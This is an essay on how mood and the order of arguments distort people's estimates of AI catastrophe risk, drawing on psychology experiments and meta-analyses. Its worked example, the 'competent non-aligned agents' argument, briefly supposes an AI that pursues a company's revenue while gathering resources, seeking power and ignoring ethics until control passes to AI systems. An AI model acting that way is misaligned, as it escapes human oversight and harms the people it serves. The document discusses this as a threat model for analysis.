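# How mood and the order of arguments affect judgements of AI risk, and how to correct for them

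## What is being judged, and what counts as a bias

Many people who think about the future of artificial intelligence estimate their P(doom), the probability they assign to advanced AI causing human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. Nothing like this has happened before, so they can't calculate the probability from past frequencies and mostly rely on weighing arguments. Their mood and the order in which they consider the arguments can affect their estimates. Psychologists have studied both influences for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI.

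Suppose a reader reads an argument for AI catastrophe late on a Sunday, after a bad week, and estimates the probability of catastrophe at 30%. On Thursday, rested and cheerful, she rereads the same text and estimates 12%. Which estimate should she keep, and can she learn anything about the argument from either?

### Three questions

She has to answer three different questions with a single number: whether the argument is good, whether it moved her, and whether she accepts its conclusion.

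Argument quality is how much support the premises have and how strongly they support the conclusion, regardless of who reads them or in what state. Persuasiveness is how far an argument shifts readers' views. Comparing a reader's estimate before and after reading measures persuasiveness but not quality. Scholars of argument routinely distinguish the two. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002), for instance, sets out what a sound arguer owes an audience, including a clear claim, stated support and a defence against objections, and treats the persuasive effect of such conduct as a separate question.

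Accepting an argument's conclusion is also different from judging the argument to be good. A reader can think an argument poor but believe its conclusion on other grounds, or find no flaw in an argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives the example of Zeno's contemporaries, who were right to think his proofs that motion is impossible were flawed, though they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to identify the flaw.

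That licence is easy to abuse, and Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, uses two cases to distinguish its use from its abuse. Cebes is sure that humans have no immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a flaw. In the other, his conviction makes him read the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and he finds an equivocation. He ends up unmoved both times, but only in the second version has he learned anything about the argument. Similarly, a reader who dismisses AI catastrophe as science fiction and infers that a premise must be wrong somewhere has not yet judged the argument, and neither has a reader who already expects catastrophe and accepts each premise without scrutiny. Kelly also cites evidence that people are significantly better at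 catching a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion it supports.

### An argument to work with

It helps to have a definite argument in view. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, collected ten for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and invited readers to vote on them. The list opens with the argument from "competent non-aligned agents", which runs roughly as follows:

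1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that the systems pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be highly competent, because developers build or select them to be, and so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AI systems will mostly control the future, and will steer it against human welfare and values.

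A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, gives the reasons. Companies have a financial incentive to build goal-directed systems, and training may also produce them unintentionally. Nobody has written down what humans want in a form that a developer could install. Most goals also give a capable system incentives to acquire knowledge and power. An AI whose only goal is to raise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a time, while gathering resources and ignoring ethics except where breaking the law would still cost too much. Control could then pass to AI systems quickly, through some very powerful technology, or gradually, as they accumulate more resources than people do.

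The longer version also makes two assumptions that are easy to miss: that humanity will at some point develop AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and that nobody will make any further special effort to reduce the danger. Its conclusion is therefore about what happens by default. A reader who expects people to make such efforts and succeed can accept every step and still have a low P(doom).

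Grace and Young give three counterarguments. First, AI systems may not generally end up with goals that harm people. Second, competence is only one source of power, and greater competence may not outweigh all the other sources in time. Third, the argument seems to apply to human groups such as corporations, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

AI Impacts adds several more counterarguments. Advanced AI would have to outdo people with the best available technology, including other AI systems, and its lead over them may not be large. Some important tasks may also leave little room for improvement, just as no machine can outplay a careful human at tic-tac-toe. The goal-directedness that makes a system valuable may be mild, like that of a horse, which is useful to its owner without zealously optimising anything. *Counterarguments to the basic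 AI x-risk case*, also by AI Impacts, argues that commercial pressure and training may each favour a different kind of behaviour, though both are loosely called goal-directedness. Human values also vary a good deal, and an AI's imperfect goals might still fall within that range.

AI Impacts judges the argument "suggestive but not watertight". On this view, each premise has a substantial probability, so the conclusion has a non-negligible one. That verdict is sensible, but it is compatible with a wide range of estimates, so our reader could have cited it to support 30% on Sunday and 12% on Thursday.

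### When order is an error

Now suppose she reads the argument together with its counterarguments. Her final judgement shows a primacy effect if what she read first influences it more, and a recency effect if what she read last does. Both effects seem to be faults in her judgement.

Kelly imagines someone who consults two equally reliable authorities with opposite opinions and believes whichever one they hear first. This person's final belief may depend on which authority's office was nearer, or on a coin flip. This violates a principle philosophers call the commutativity of evidence: if the total evidence is the same, the order in which it arrived makes no difference to what it is reasonable to believe.

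Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose the reader's baseline estimate (the probability she writes down before reading) is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. She then meets evidence that favours the claim 4 to 1, meaning that she would be four times as likely to meet it if the claim were true as if it were false. Under Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by four, which makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. Equally strong evidence against the claim divides the odds by four and returns her to 50%. In the reverse order, she goes down to 20% and then back up to 50%. The order makes no difference because the same factors multiply to the same total either way. On the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the favourable evidence adds 1.39 and the unfavourable evidence subtracts 1.39, so order makes no difference there either. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves the result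 in general and notes that it is folklore but that authors seldom state it, partly because the usual notation for conditional probability cannot express it.

One natural habit that breaks the rule is moving halfway towards the opinion of each person one reads. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* works through the case of someone at 50% who hears from one equally trustworthy friend at 10% and another at 90%.

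| Method | Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 4 to 1 for, then 4 to 1 against | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Bayes' rule | 4 to 1 against, then 4 to 1 for | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Moving halfway | friend at 10%, then friend at 90% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Moving halfway | friend at 90%, then friend at 10% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Moving halfway towards each new opinion favours whoever spoke last, because each new average dilutes all the earlier opinions. Giving one's own view double weight narrows the gap to 54% against 46%, and averaging all three opinions at once removes it, giving 50%. A reader can therefore produce a recency effect without any lapse of memory or attention, by correctly following a bad averaging procedure.

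The rule also gives researchers a test for bias that they can apply to real arguments, even though nobody knows how strong those arguments really are. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that knowing what a person believed before and after reading is not enough to show bias, because people who start from different beliefs may rationally respond to the same information differently. Comparing orders avoids this problem because the same information should have the same effect on the final judgement, whatever order it comes in.

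Little and Nunnari tested this with American ballot propositions. When participants only had to evaluate a proposition, an endorsement from their own party had no more effect if they saw it before the reasons for and against than if they saw it after. Timing did matter when participants were assigned a side to argue. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the outset, the difference was nearly 12%. Both groups read the same information, so the extra gap is hard to justify.

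### When order may matter

The calculations above assume that an argument has the same strength whatever else the reader has read, which is often false. Grace and Young warn that their ten arguments often do not rest on independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe. Suppose two such arguments are worth 4 to 1 each but, because they overlap, only 6 to 1 together. Whichever comes first takes the reader from 50% to 80%, and the other adds only six points. The order determines which argument seems impressive, but it should not change the final 86%.

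One argument can also change what another means. Someone who has just read about the horse will take "goal-directed" in a weaker sense than someone who has not, and so will see a larger step from goals to catastrophe. Gardiner allows that there may be special cases like this, where early evidence properly affects how one interprets what comes later, so the reverse order ought to give a different answer. The exception is narrower than it sounds for written arguments, because a reader can return to the first page with the horse in mind and then has the same information as someone who read about the horse first.

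Another exception, harder to dismiss, is that speakers choose their order, so the order itself can carry information. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* gives an example. Most people who are told that Alice is sick and Bob visits Alice think well of Bob, but if they are told that Bob visits Alice and Alice is sick, they may become suspicious of him. The two reports are logically identical, but people usually narrate events in the order they happened, so a listener can reasonably draw a conclusion from the order. Similarly, a reader may reasonably guess that an author has put the best argument first, or saved it for last. *Inferring the importance of arguments* proposes that such expectations help to produce both primacy and recency effects. *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007) found an order effect when readers could apply such an expectation,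 but no reliable effect when the experimenters had discredited it. The number of reasons may also carry information. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues argue that a listener who grows suspicious of a speaker with too many reasons may be rationally inferring that the speaker expected disagreement.

The argument a reader meets first affects how closely she examines the next one. If the argument for catastrophe has already convinced her, she will search the corporations objection for weaknesses, and she may find a real one that a reader who met the objection first would have missed. The two readers then have different thoughts about the same texts. Kelly counts the alternative explanations a person has thought of as part of that person's evidence in a broad sense, so on his account neither reader has broken the rule. But he adds that anyone who knows about this tendency has reason to suspect that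 her evidence leans towards whatever she believed first, and should be less confident of that belief.

An order effect is clearly an error when the reader knows that chance or convenience set the order and she ends up with the same materials whatever the order.

### Why mood is harder

For mood, the important distinction is between incidental and integral emotion. Incidental emotion is a mood or emotion whose cause is unrelated to the matter being judged. Integral emotion is caused by the matter itself, such as the fear that an argument about extinction produces. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker asks them to help a starving seven-year-old. The person's feeling on seeing the child's photograph is integral, and their good mood from the sunshine is incidental. The two kinds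 of emotion usually occur together, and a person can easily mistake the good mood for a reaction to the request. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) adds that incidental emotion typically carries over from one situation to the next without the person's awareness.

Purely incidental emotion, like the order of the arguments, should not move the reader's estimate at all. Her bad week has no bearing on whether developers can give an AI system acceptable goals. But the argument also produces feelings of its own. If she has understood that its conclusion concerns the death of everyone she knows, some fear is a natural response to the content, whether or not the fear is also evidence. Such integral emotions can still be inaccurate. Lerner and colleagues give the example of people who drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving the same distance is much more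 likely to kill them.

An experimenter can swap the order of two arguments without changing a word of either, but nobody can remove integral fear and be sure that nothing else has changed. A version of the argument that frightens no one may well be a different argument, or one that its readers have not taken in.

Our reader can't easily tell what caused the 18-point gap between her estimates. Her mood had changed by Thursday, but she was also on her second reading and had had four days to think of objections. Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can permit more than one degree of confidence. If they are wrong, and if she thought of nothing new between readings, at least one of her numbers is mistaken. It need not be Sunday's, because a cheerful mood can also distort judgement. Splitting the difference at 21% would be a guess that the two moods misled her by equal amounts in opposite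 directions.

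## How far mood moves estimates of danger

Our reader's estimate was 18 points higher on Sunday than on Thursday. Experiments suggest that a bad week could explain part of a gap that large, but probably not all of it. If the average effect of fear in the laboratory carried over to P(doom), it would raise an estimate of 10% to roughly 15%. Fear usually raises estimates of danger and good cheer usually lowers them, but anger has done both, so a bad mood doesn't always raise them. A very large recent experiment found that emotions had no effect on the risks people took with money.

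None of these experiments asked about AI, so the figures are only a guide to what mood might do to a P(doom).

### Why a mood might change an estimate

One explanation is that a low mood makes unhappy memories easier to retrieve, and people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. A gloomy reader who wonders how often new technologies go badly wrong will therefore think of more disasters than she would on a good day. She concludes that disasters are common, although she has learned nothing new about technology.

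Another explanation is that people mistake their mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Our reader asks herself how she feels about very capable AI instead of searching for examples. She feels bad because of her week, but takes the feeling as a sign that such AI is dangerous. People are most tempted to take this shortcut when a question is hard and there is no record to consult, as with P(doom). If this explanation is right, she should stop making the mistake once she notices where the feeling came from.

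Both explanations fit mood-congruent judgement, people's tendency to judge events more likely when the events match their mood in tone. In their simplest form, both also imply that any unpleasant mood makes bad events seem more likely.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed an alternative, the appraisal-tendency framework. They argued that an emotion includes a view of the situation as well as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but as *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* explains, fear involves a sense of uncertainty and little personal control, whereas anger involves certainty and control. People carry that view over to the next thing they judge. A reader still shaken by a medical scare may readily believe that nobody will be able to control competent non-aligned agents, while one still furious with her landlord may readily believe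 that people will solve the problem. Both are in a bad mood, but on this account their estimates of danger should move in opposite directions. Happiness also involves certainty and control, so its effect should be more like that of anger than that of fear.

### Sad stories and unrelated deaths

The best-known experiments on mood and risk are by Amos Tversky and Eric Johnson, who published a one-page early report, *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, in 1981 and the full account in 1983. Participants who believed they were in a study of newspaper reporting read a graphic story about one person's death, which left them feeling much more depressed than a control group who had read nothing. The story contained almost no information about how common such deaths were. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, the participants estimated how many people die from various causes.

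Participants raised all their estimates, by about 40% on average, and the topic of the story made no difference. If they had treated a story about leukaemia only as evidence about leukaemia, they would have raised their estimate for that disease alone. Generalising to similar dangers would also have raised their estimates for stomach and lung cancer, but not for tornadoes or plane crashes.

In a third experiment, some participants read a story about a series of bad things happening to the main character, with no mention of death or danger. This story had almost the same effect as the stories about deaths, and it also changed estimates of how common bankruptcy and divorce were. The 1983 paper also reported that a happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount, so cheerful readers have as much reason to check their estimates as gloomy ones.

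These results count against the memory explanation, since a story about leukaemia should bring cancer to mind more readily than tornadoes. They don't rule it out, because a low mood might make all unhappy memories easier to retrieve. But they fit better with the idea that participants misread their own mood, which would affect their answers to any unpleasant question.

Like someone estimating P(doom), participants in these experiments were judging facts about the world rather than their own prospects. But they had at least a vague knowledge of death rates, and nobody has similar knowledge of AI catastrophes. Mood may have more influence when people know less, but the experiments didn't test that.

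Sad stories read in a laboratory are also an unusual source of moods. Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, instead studied the moods that people already had. In three studies, of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, they found mood-congruent judgement on matters unrelated to the participants themselves. A happy person, for example, thinks good weather more likely, relative to bad, than an unhappy person does. The studies covered a range of specific emotions and tasks, and included a statewide sample outside the laboratory.

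Studies of natural moods don't assign moods at random. People in low spirits may have had worse luck, and so may have good reason to expect more of it. This is a serious problem when people are predicting their own health or the future of their marriage, but much less so when they are predicting the weather, which is a good reason to prefer studies of judgements about things like the weather.

The specific emotion may also matter, not just whether the mood is good or bad. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reported four studies of this. Sadness made people think sad events were more likely, and anger made them think angering events were more likely. If so, the effect of a bad mood on P(doom) depends partly on how the reader pictures the catastrophe. Someone who pictures a tragedy that nobody intended might give a higher estimate when sad,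 while someone who pictures reckless companies risking other people's lives might give a higher one when angry.

### Does anger make people less worried?

Under the appraisal-tendency framework, anger should generally lower estimates of danger. Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four studies that support this. The first three, with 75, 601 and 118 participants, measured how fearful or angry people generally were, and the fourth induced the emotions. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

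The same contrast appeared in Americans' reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies. This doesn't show whether angry people saw less danger than they would have if calm, because anger and fear could both have raised their estimates, with fear raising them more.

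*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) is the best check so far on the 2001 results. It is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The researchers asked 780 American online workers how prone they were to fear, anger, happiness and hope. The workers then judged whether each of 23 future events was more or less likely to happen to them than to other workers of the same age and gender. The events included having a heart attack within ten years and travelling to Europe.

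Overall, the results matched the original ones. More fearful people were more pessimistic, and angrier and happier people were more optimistic. But anger was linked to optimism only after the analysis held fear and happiness constant. Angrier people also tended to be more fearful and less happy, and in the unadjusted data they were slightly more pessimistic (r = −0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). A reader trying to work out how anger affects her own judgement can't hold her fear constant in the same way.

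Lerner and Keltner had reported the same pattern for positive and negative events, but in the replication, fear and anger were both associated with pessimism about negative events such as accidents, illness and theft, even after the adjustment. AI catastrophe is a negative event, so this result matters most for P(doom), and it doesn't support the idea that angry readers will underestimate the danger. Hope is supposed to resemble fear in its uncertainty and lack of control, so Lu and colleagues expected hopeful people to be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but hopeful people were optimistic about them. The editor's recommendation after peer review was titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), which is a fair summary of the results.

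The replication covered only the first three original studies, so it did not test whether making someone angry or afraid changes her estimates. Being prone to fear is different from being temporarily afraid. The objection about luck applies here too, since a person with poor health and an insecure job may have good reason to be fearful and may be right to think she is more likely than her peers to fall ill.

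### The average effect of fear

Fear has the largest body of evidence. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 separate samples, with 9,544 participants. It covered both estimates of risk and choices between risky options, but only incidental fear and anxiety. On average, more fearful people saw more risk or took less of it, with a correlation of 0.22.

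That figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for several results coming from the same people. The averages below are simpler, which is partly why most of them are lower.

| Group of results | Number of results | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters induced the fear | 52 | 0.15 |
| Naturally varying fear, people without a clinical diagnosis | 65 | 0.16 |
| Naturally varying fear, comparisons with clinically anxious people | 19 | 0.33 |
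| Estimates of how likely something is | 43 | 0.17 |
| Choices between risky options | 73 | 0.19 |
| Fear induced with film clips | 6 | 0.08 |
| Fear induced with still images | 8 | 0.33 |

The most relevant figure for our reader is 0.15, because it comes from experiments that induced fear, and only such experiments can show that fear causes caution. A reader with an anxiety disorder may have more reason to be careful, since the figure for clinically anxious people is larger. But results for that group ranged from slightly below zero to 0.84, and they don't show whether anxiety caused the caution.

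The variation matters at least as much as the average. Across all 136 results, the correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies fear was associated with significantly more risk-taking. The type of participant and the use of real money explained some of this variation, but Wake and colleagues could not explain most of it. They also found that effects were not reliably larger in studies where people reported stronger fear. If the same is true within one person, our reader can't use how upset she feels to work out how far her estimate has moved.

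Some of the experiments compared frightened people with people in a neutral state, and others compared them with angry people. If anger lowers perceived risk, the gap between fear and anger should be wider than the gap between fear and neutrality. Instead, the gap was 0.13 for anger and 0.25 for neutrality. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 15 results used anger for comparison, but it is another reason to doubt that anger reliably lowers perceived risk.

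### A large experiment that found nothing

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) is far larger than any of the experiments on induced emotion described so far. Its 7,000 participants were online workers, and the researchers published a detailed analysis plan beforehand. Some participants watched film clips chosen to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, then made risky decisions for real money. A control group made the decisions without watching anything. The clips strongly produced the intended emotions in a separate group that rated them.

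People who had watched pleasant clips took about as much risk as people who had watched unpleasant ones, and neither group differed detectably from the control group. If the participants were evenly divided, each group had around a thousand people, so the experiment would very probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.15 average in earlier experiments.

The use of real money doesn't easily explain the result either, since Wake and colleagues had found larger effects when money was at stake (0.30) than when it wasn't (0.16). Film clips may be part of the explanation, since they produced an average effect of just 0.08 in the earlier studies, though that average comes from only six results. The earlier literature may also exaggerate the effect. Wake and colleagues found little sign that researchers had published only their successes, but such checks are less trustworthy when results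 vary as much as these do.

Still, the experiment measured choices, whereas P(doom) is a belief. When someone chooses between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20, the experimenter has told her the probability, so her mood can only affect how much she wants the money or dislikes uncertainty. Someone estimating P(doom) has to supply the probability herself, and Tversky and Johnson found mood could change such estimates.

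Even when people have to judge the probability for themselves, their choices may not reveal a change in belief. A frightened person may think a loss is more likely and so want to avoid a gamble, but also be drawn to it because she hopes a win would cheer her up. If the two influences cancel out, her choice will stay the same although her belief has changed. *Chasing emotional losses* found that people in negative emotional states tended to take more risk, and interprets this as an attempt to feel better.

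In the 2025 replication, more fearful participants were more pessimistic about future events (r = −0.39 between fear and optimism). But when the same participants chose between a safe and a risky programme for dealing with a pandemic, fear was almost unrelated to their choices (r = −0.03). Lu and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues, which found no evidence that incidental fear, sadness or positive emotion affected risky decisions, but did find that anger increased risk-taking.

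In the results that Wake and colleagues combined, the average effects on estimates and choices were almost the same, so we shouldn't conclude that mood affects all beliefs and no choices. In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters and colleagues (2025) found that emotions carried over into how people valued risky options, more strongly when the odds were ambiguous, but only among men. They also questioned some of the links between specific emotions and risk-taking claimed in earlier research. The 2026 result is best read as a reason to expect a smaller effect on beliefs than the older studies suggest. We would need an equally large experiment on probability estimates to find out whether there is any effect at all.

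### When the emotion is about the danger itself

The research so far mostly concerns incidental emotion. Integral emotion, such as fear of the catastrophe itself, can have different effects.

*Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants to compare the two kinds of emotion directly. To keep the emotion the same in both conditions, Ferrer and Ellis varied the question. They made participants afraid or angry about one threat, then asked either about that threat, which made the emotion integral, or about something else, which made it incidental.

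Incidental anger (anger unrelated to the risk) lowered perceived risk, as Lerner and Keltner would predict, but integral anger (anger about the risk itself) raised it. When both kinds of emotion changed perceived risk in the same direction, the integral emotion had the larger effect.

So whether anger raises or lowers a reader's estimate of danger may depend on its cause. Her P(doom) may fall a little if she is angry with her landlord, but it may well rise if she is angry with AI companies for taking risks with her life. This could help explain why other studies have found inconsistent effects of anger. It's less clear what happens if she is angry with the people warning about AI, because that anger is related to the subject but isn't directed at the danger.

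The larger effect of integral emotion doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias, because whatever makes someone angry about a threat may also give her reasons to think it serious. A report that a company ignored its own safety tests, for example, would make her angry and would also be evidence of danger. The comparison does show that figures for incidental emotion, including the 0.15 for induced fear, may be poor guides to the effect of a frightening argument.

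Feelings about a technology can also affect estimates of its benefits. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2022) reported two studies in which people who thought a technology riskier also thought it less beneficial. This held across three technologies, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful. The studies also found evidence that incidental mood can affect the strength of this link. A reader whose P(doom) has risen can check whether AI's benefits now seem smaller to her too. If they do, and she has read nothing about the benefits, a general feeling about AI may have caused both changes.

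### From an effect size to a probability

Someone who estimates the risk at 10% can't tell directly from a correlation of 0.15 how far her mood may have moved that estimate. Converting the correlation into a change in her estimate takes two steps and an assumption.

The first step is to express the effect as a difference between two groups. If half the participants are frightened and half are not, a correlation of r means the groups' average estimates differ by 2r/√(1−r²) standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual estimates are spread around their group's average. For r = 0.15, the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations.

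The second step needs a figure for that spread. Purely for illustration, we can assume that people's estimates of P(doom) have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If the typical estimate is 10%, about two-thirds of people's estimates then fall between 2% and 33%. Fear raises the average estimate by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 in log-odds, from −2.20 (10%) to −1.75 (about 15%).

The table shows the same calculation for other starting estimates. It also shows the results for the weaker effect of film clips and for the overall average, which includes clinically anxious people.

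| Estimate without the fear | Film clips (r = 0.08) | Induced fear (r = 0.15) | Overall average (r = 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The same shift in log-odds adds more percentage points near the middle of the scale than near the bottom. With r = 0.15, someone who starts at 50% moves up 11 points, while someone who starts at 5% moves up 3, which raises their estimate by more than half. A cheerful mood might produce an equal shift in the other direction, which would lower an estimate of 10% to about 7%.

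These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread. If estimates had a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the same correlation would imply a rise from 10% to 13%, and if it were 2.5, a rise from 10% to 19%. This is a weakness in the method, because there is no obvious reason why a bad mood should move each person's estimate further when people disagree more with one another. Tversky and Johnson's result provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the spread. Their participants' estimates rose by about 40%, which would raise an estimate of 10% to 14%. The two answers are close, but a different assumed spread would have put them further apart.

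These results are also averages over groups. A group's average estimate can rise from 10% to 15% because everyone's estimate rose a little, or because a few people's rose a lot and the rest stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much mood would change a particular reader's estimate.

Her own gap, from 12% to 30%, is about 1.15 in log-odds. If her mood didn't affect Thursday's 12% and gloom raised Sunday's estimate by a typical 0.45, she should have answered about 18% on Sunday. But she was cheerful on Thursday, which may have lowered that estimate. If cheer lowered it as much as gloom raised Sunday's, the total shift is 0.9, which would take her from 12% to 25%. Even on that generous assumption, average mood effects leave 5 points unexplained. She may be more sensitive to mood than most people, or the second reading and the days in between may account for the rest.

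## How emotion changes the weighing of an argument

Mood can change our reader's estimate of danger directly, but it can also change how much the quality of an argument matters to her. In several small experiments, people in a worse mood changed their minds after strong arguments but not after weak ones, while people in a better mood responded about equally to both. These results suggest that the estimate she made on Sunday, when she was gloomy, may deserve more trust than the one she made on Thursday, when she was cheerful, but in a recent study of fallacies, readers who felt sad or afraid were the worst at identifying the mistake.

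### How to measure scrutiny

Researchers can't directly observe how closely someone examines an argument, so they usually write a strong message and a weak message for the same conclusion. They put participants in different moods and give each participant one of the messages. Petty and Briñol (2015) explain the reasoning in *Emotion and persuasion*. The quality of the arguments should matter more to people who examine them carefully. Other people rely on simpler cues, such as the number of arguments or the speaker's credibility, so they react to both messages in much the same way. A larger difference between reactions to the strong and weak messages therefore indicates closer scrutiny.

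A strong message about competent non-aligned agents might explain why companies profit from building AI agents and why nobody knows how to give them acceptable goals. A weak one might point out that films have warned about robots for decades. Suppose everyone starts with a P(doom) of 10%. Careful readers end at 20% after the strong message and 12% after the weak one, while careless readers end at 16% after either. The strength of the message makes an eight-point difference to careful readers and none to careless ones, but both groups average 16%, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss this effect.

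### Happy and sad students

*Mood and persuasion* (Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 1990) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, which involved 162 female university students. In the first experiment, which had 87 participants, a control group only gave their opinions on student services fees. The other students spent 15 minutes writing about a pleasant or an unpleasant event in their lives, then heard a tape arguing for higher fees, which they opposed. The researchers told some of these students that the study was about language comprehension, and told others to pay attention to the quality of the arguments.

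The table shows the average fee, in German marks, that each group recommended afterwards. The figures come from Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), in a review also called *Mood and persuasion*. The control group recommended 48.44 marks.

| What students thought the study was about | Mood | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Happy | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
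| Language | Sad | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Quality of arguments | Happy | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |
| Quality of arguments | Sad | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |

When students thought the study was about language, only the sad ones responded more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones. Happy students recommended a higher fee after hearing the weak arguments, though their approval on a separate nine-point scale was almost the same after either set of arguments (4.6 and 4.7). Telling happy students to attend to the arguments made them favour the strong ones too.

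The students' thoughts followed the same pattern. Among sad students who thought the study was about language, 31% of the thoughts they listed were favourable after strong arguments and 6% after weak ones. For happy students, the figures were 14% and 16%.

In the second experiment, half of the 75 students did simple arithmetic while they listened. This eliminated the advantage of strong arguments among sad students but made no difference to happy ones, who apparently had not been thinking much about the message anyway.

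Happy students could still tell that the weak arguments were weak. Students in both moods rated the quality of the strong arguments about 6.0 out of 9 and the weak ones about 3.5. Mood changed how persuasive the arguments were without changing how good the students thought they were. A reader in a good mood could therefore recognise that a cheerful dismissal of AI risk is poorly argued and still be reassured by it, or recognise that a frightening scenario is poorly argued and still raise her P(doom).

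In both experiments, the average mood of the "sad" students was on the pleasant side of the midpoint. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), they averaged 6.1 in the first experiment and 5.5 in the second, compared with 7.0 and 6.4 for the happy students. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who are frightened or miserable.

### Why happy people might scrutinise less

One explanation is that happy thoughts take up attention that a person would otherwise give to the argument. Schwarz and colleagues describe experiments by Mackie and Worth in which happy readers who could read a message only once paid little attention to its quality. When they could take as long as they liked, they distinguished strong arguments from weak ones as well as readers in a neutral mood did.

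Another explanation is that happy people are less motivated to examine arguments. A bad mood suggests that something is wrong and needs attention, while a good mood suggests that all is well. Bless and colleagues' first experiment supports this explanation, because a simple instruction made happy students attend to the arguments even though the tape played at a fixed speed. Schwarz and colleagues add that Mackie and Worth's readers may have taken unlimited reading time as a sign that the experimenters wanted a careful answer. Under either explanation, a happy reader would tend to skim both frightening scenarios and cheerful dismissals, and could correct for this by deciding to examine the arguments and allowing enough time to do so.

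Happy people may also be protecting their mood. If so, they should avoid thinking hard about depressing messages but have no reason to avoid uplifting ones. In line with this, Wegener, Petty and Smith found in 1995 that happy readers scrutinised an uplifting message more than a depressing one, while sad readers scrutinised both. Petty and Briñol add that for the uplifting message, argument strength made more difference to happy readers than to sad ones. A happy reader might then examine reassuring arguments about AI risk closely and skim frightening ones, leaving her with a poor idea of how strong those are.

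Sad people may avoid depressing messages too. Handley and Lassiter (2002), in *Mood and Information Processing*, found that both happy and sad readers scrutinised an uplifting message more than a depressing one, though sad readers did so only when the researchers hadn't told them what feelings to expect. If this is right, readers in either mood may scrutinise a frightening AI scenario less than a cheerful dismissal.

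The fourth explanation is that mood affects people's confidence in their own thoughts. According to Petty and Briñol, someone who becomes happy after thinking about a message may take the feeling as a sign that her thoughts were right. Her happiness will then make arguments she thought were good more persuasive and those she thought were bad less so. A good mood that arrives after reading should therefore widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments.

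Schwarz and colleagues report an experiment with this result. The researchers induced a mood in students either before the message about fees or after it, just before the students gave their opinions. The table shows average approval on a nine-point scale.

| When the mood was induced | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Happy | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
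| Before the message | Sad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| After the message | Happy | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| After the message | Sad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Schwarz and colleagues explain the reversal differently. They suggest that happy people relied on a general impression, such as "these were pretty good arguments", while sad people recalled more details, including the less convincing ones. Under either explanation, a wide gap doesn't always mean careful thought.

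A good mood can therefore raise someone's P(doom) as well as lower it. Suppose our reader finishes a frightening scenario, finds it convincing, and gets good news before she writes down her estimate. The news may make her more confident in her judgement of the scenario and so raise her estimate. If she had just read a dismissal of AI risk and found it glib, the same news might make her reject it more firmly.

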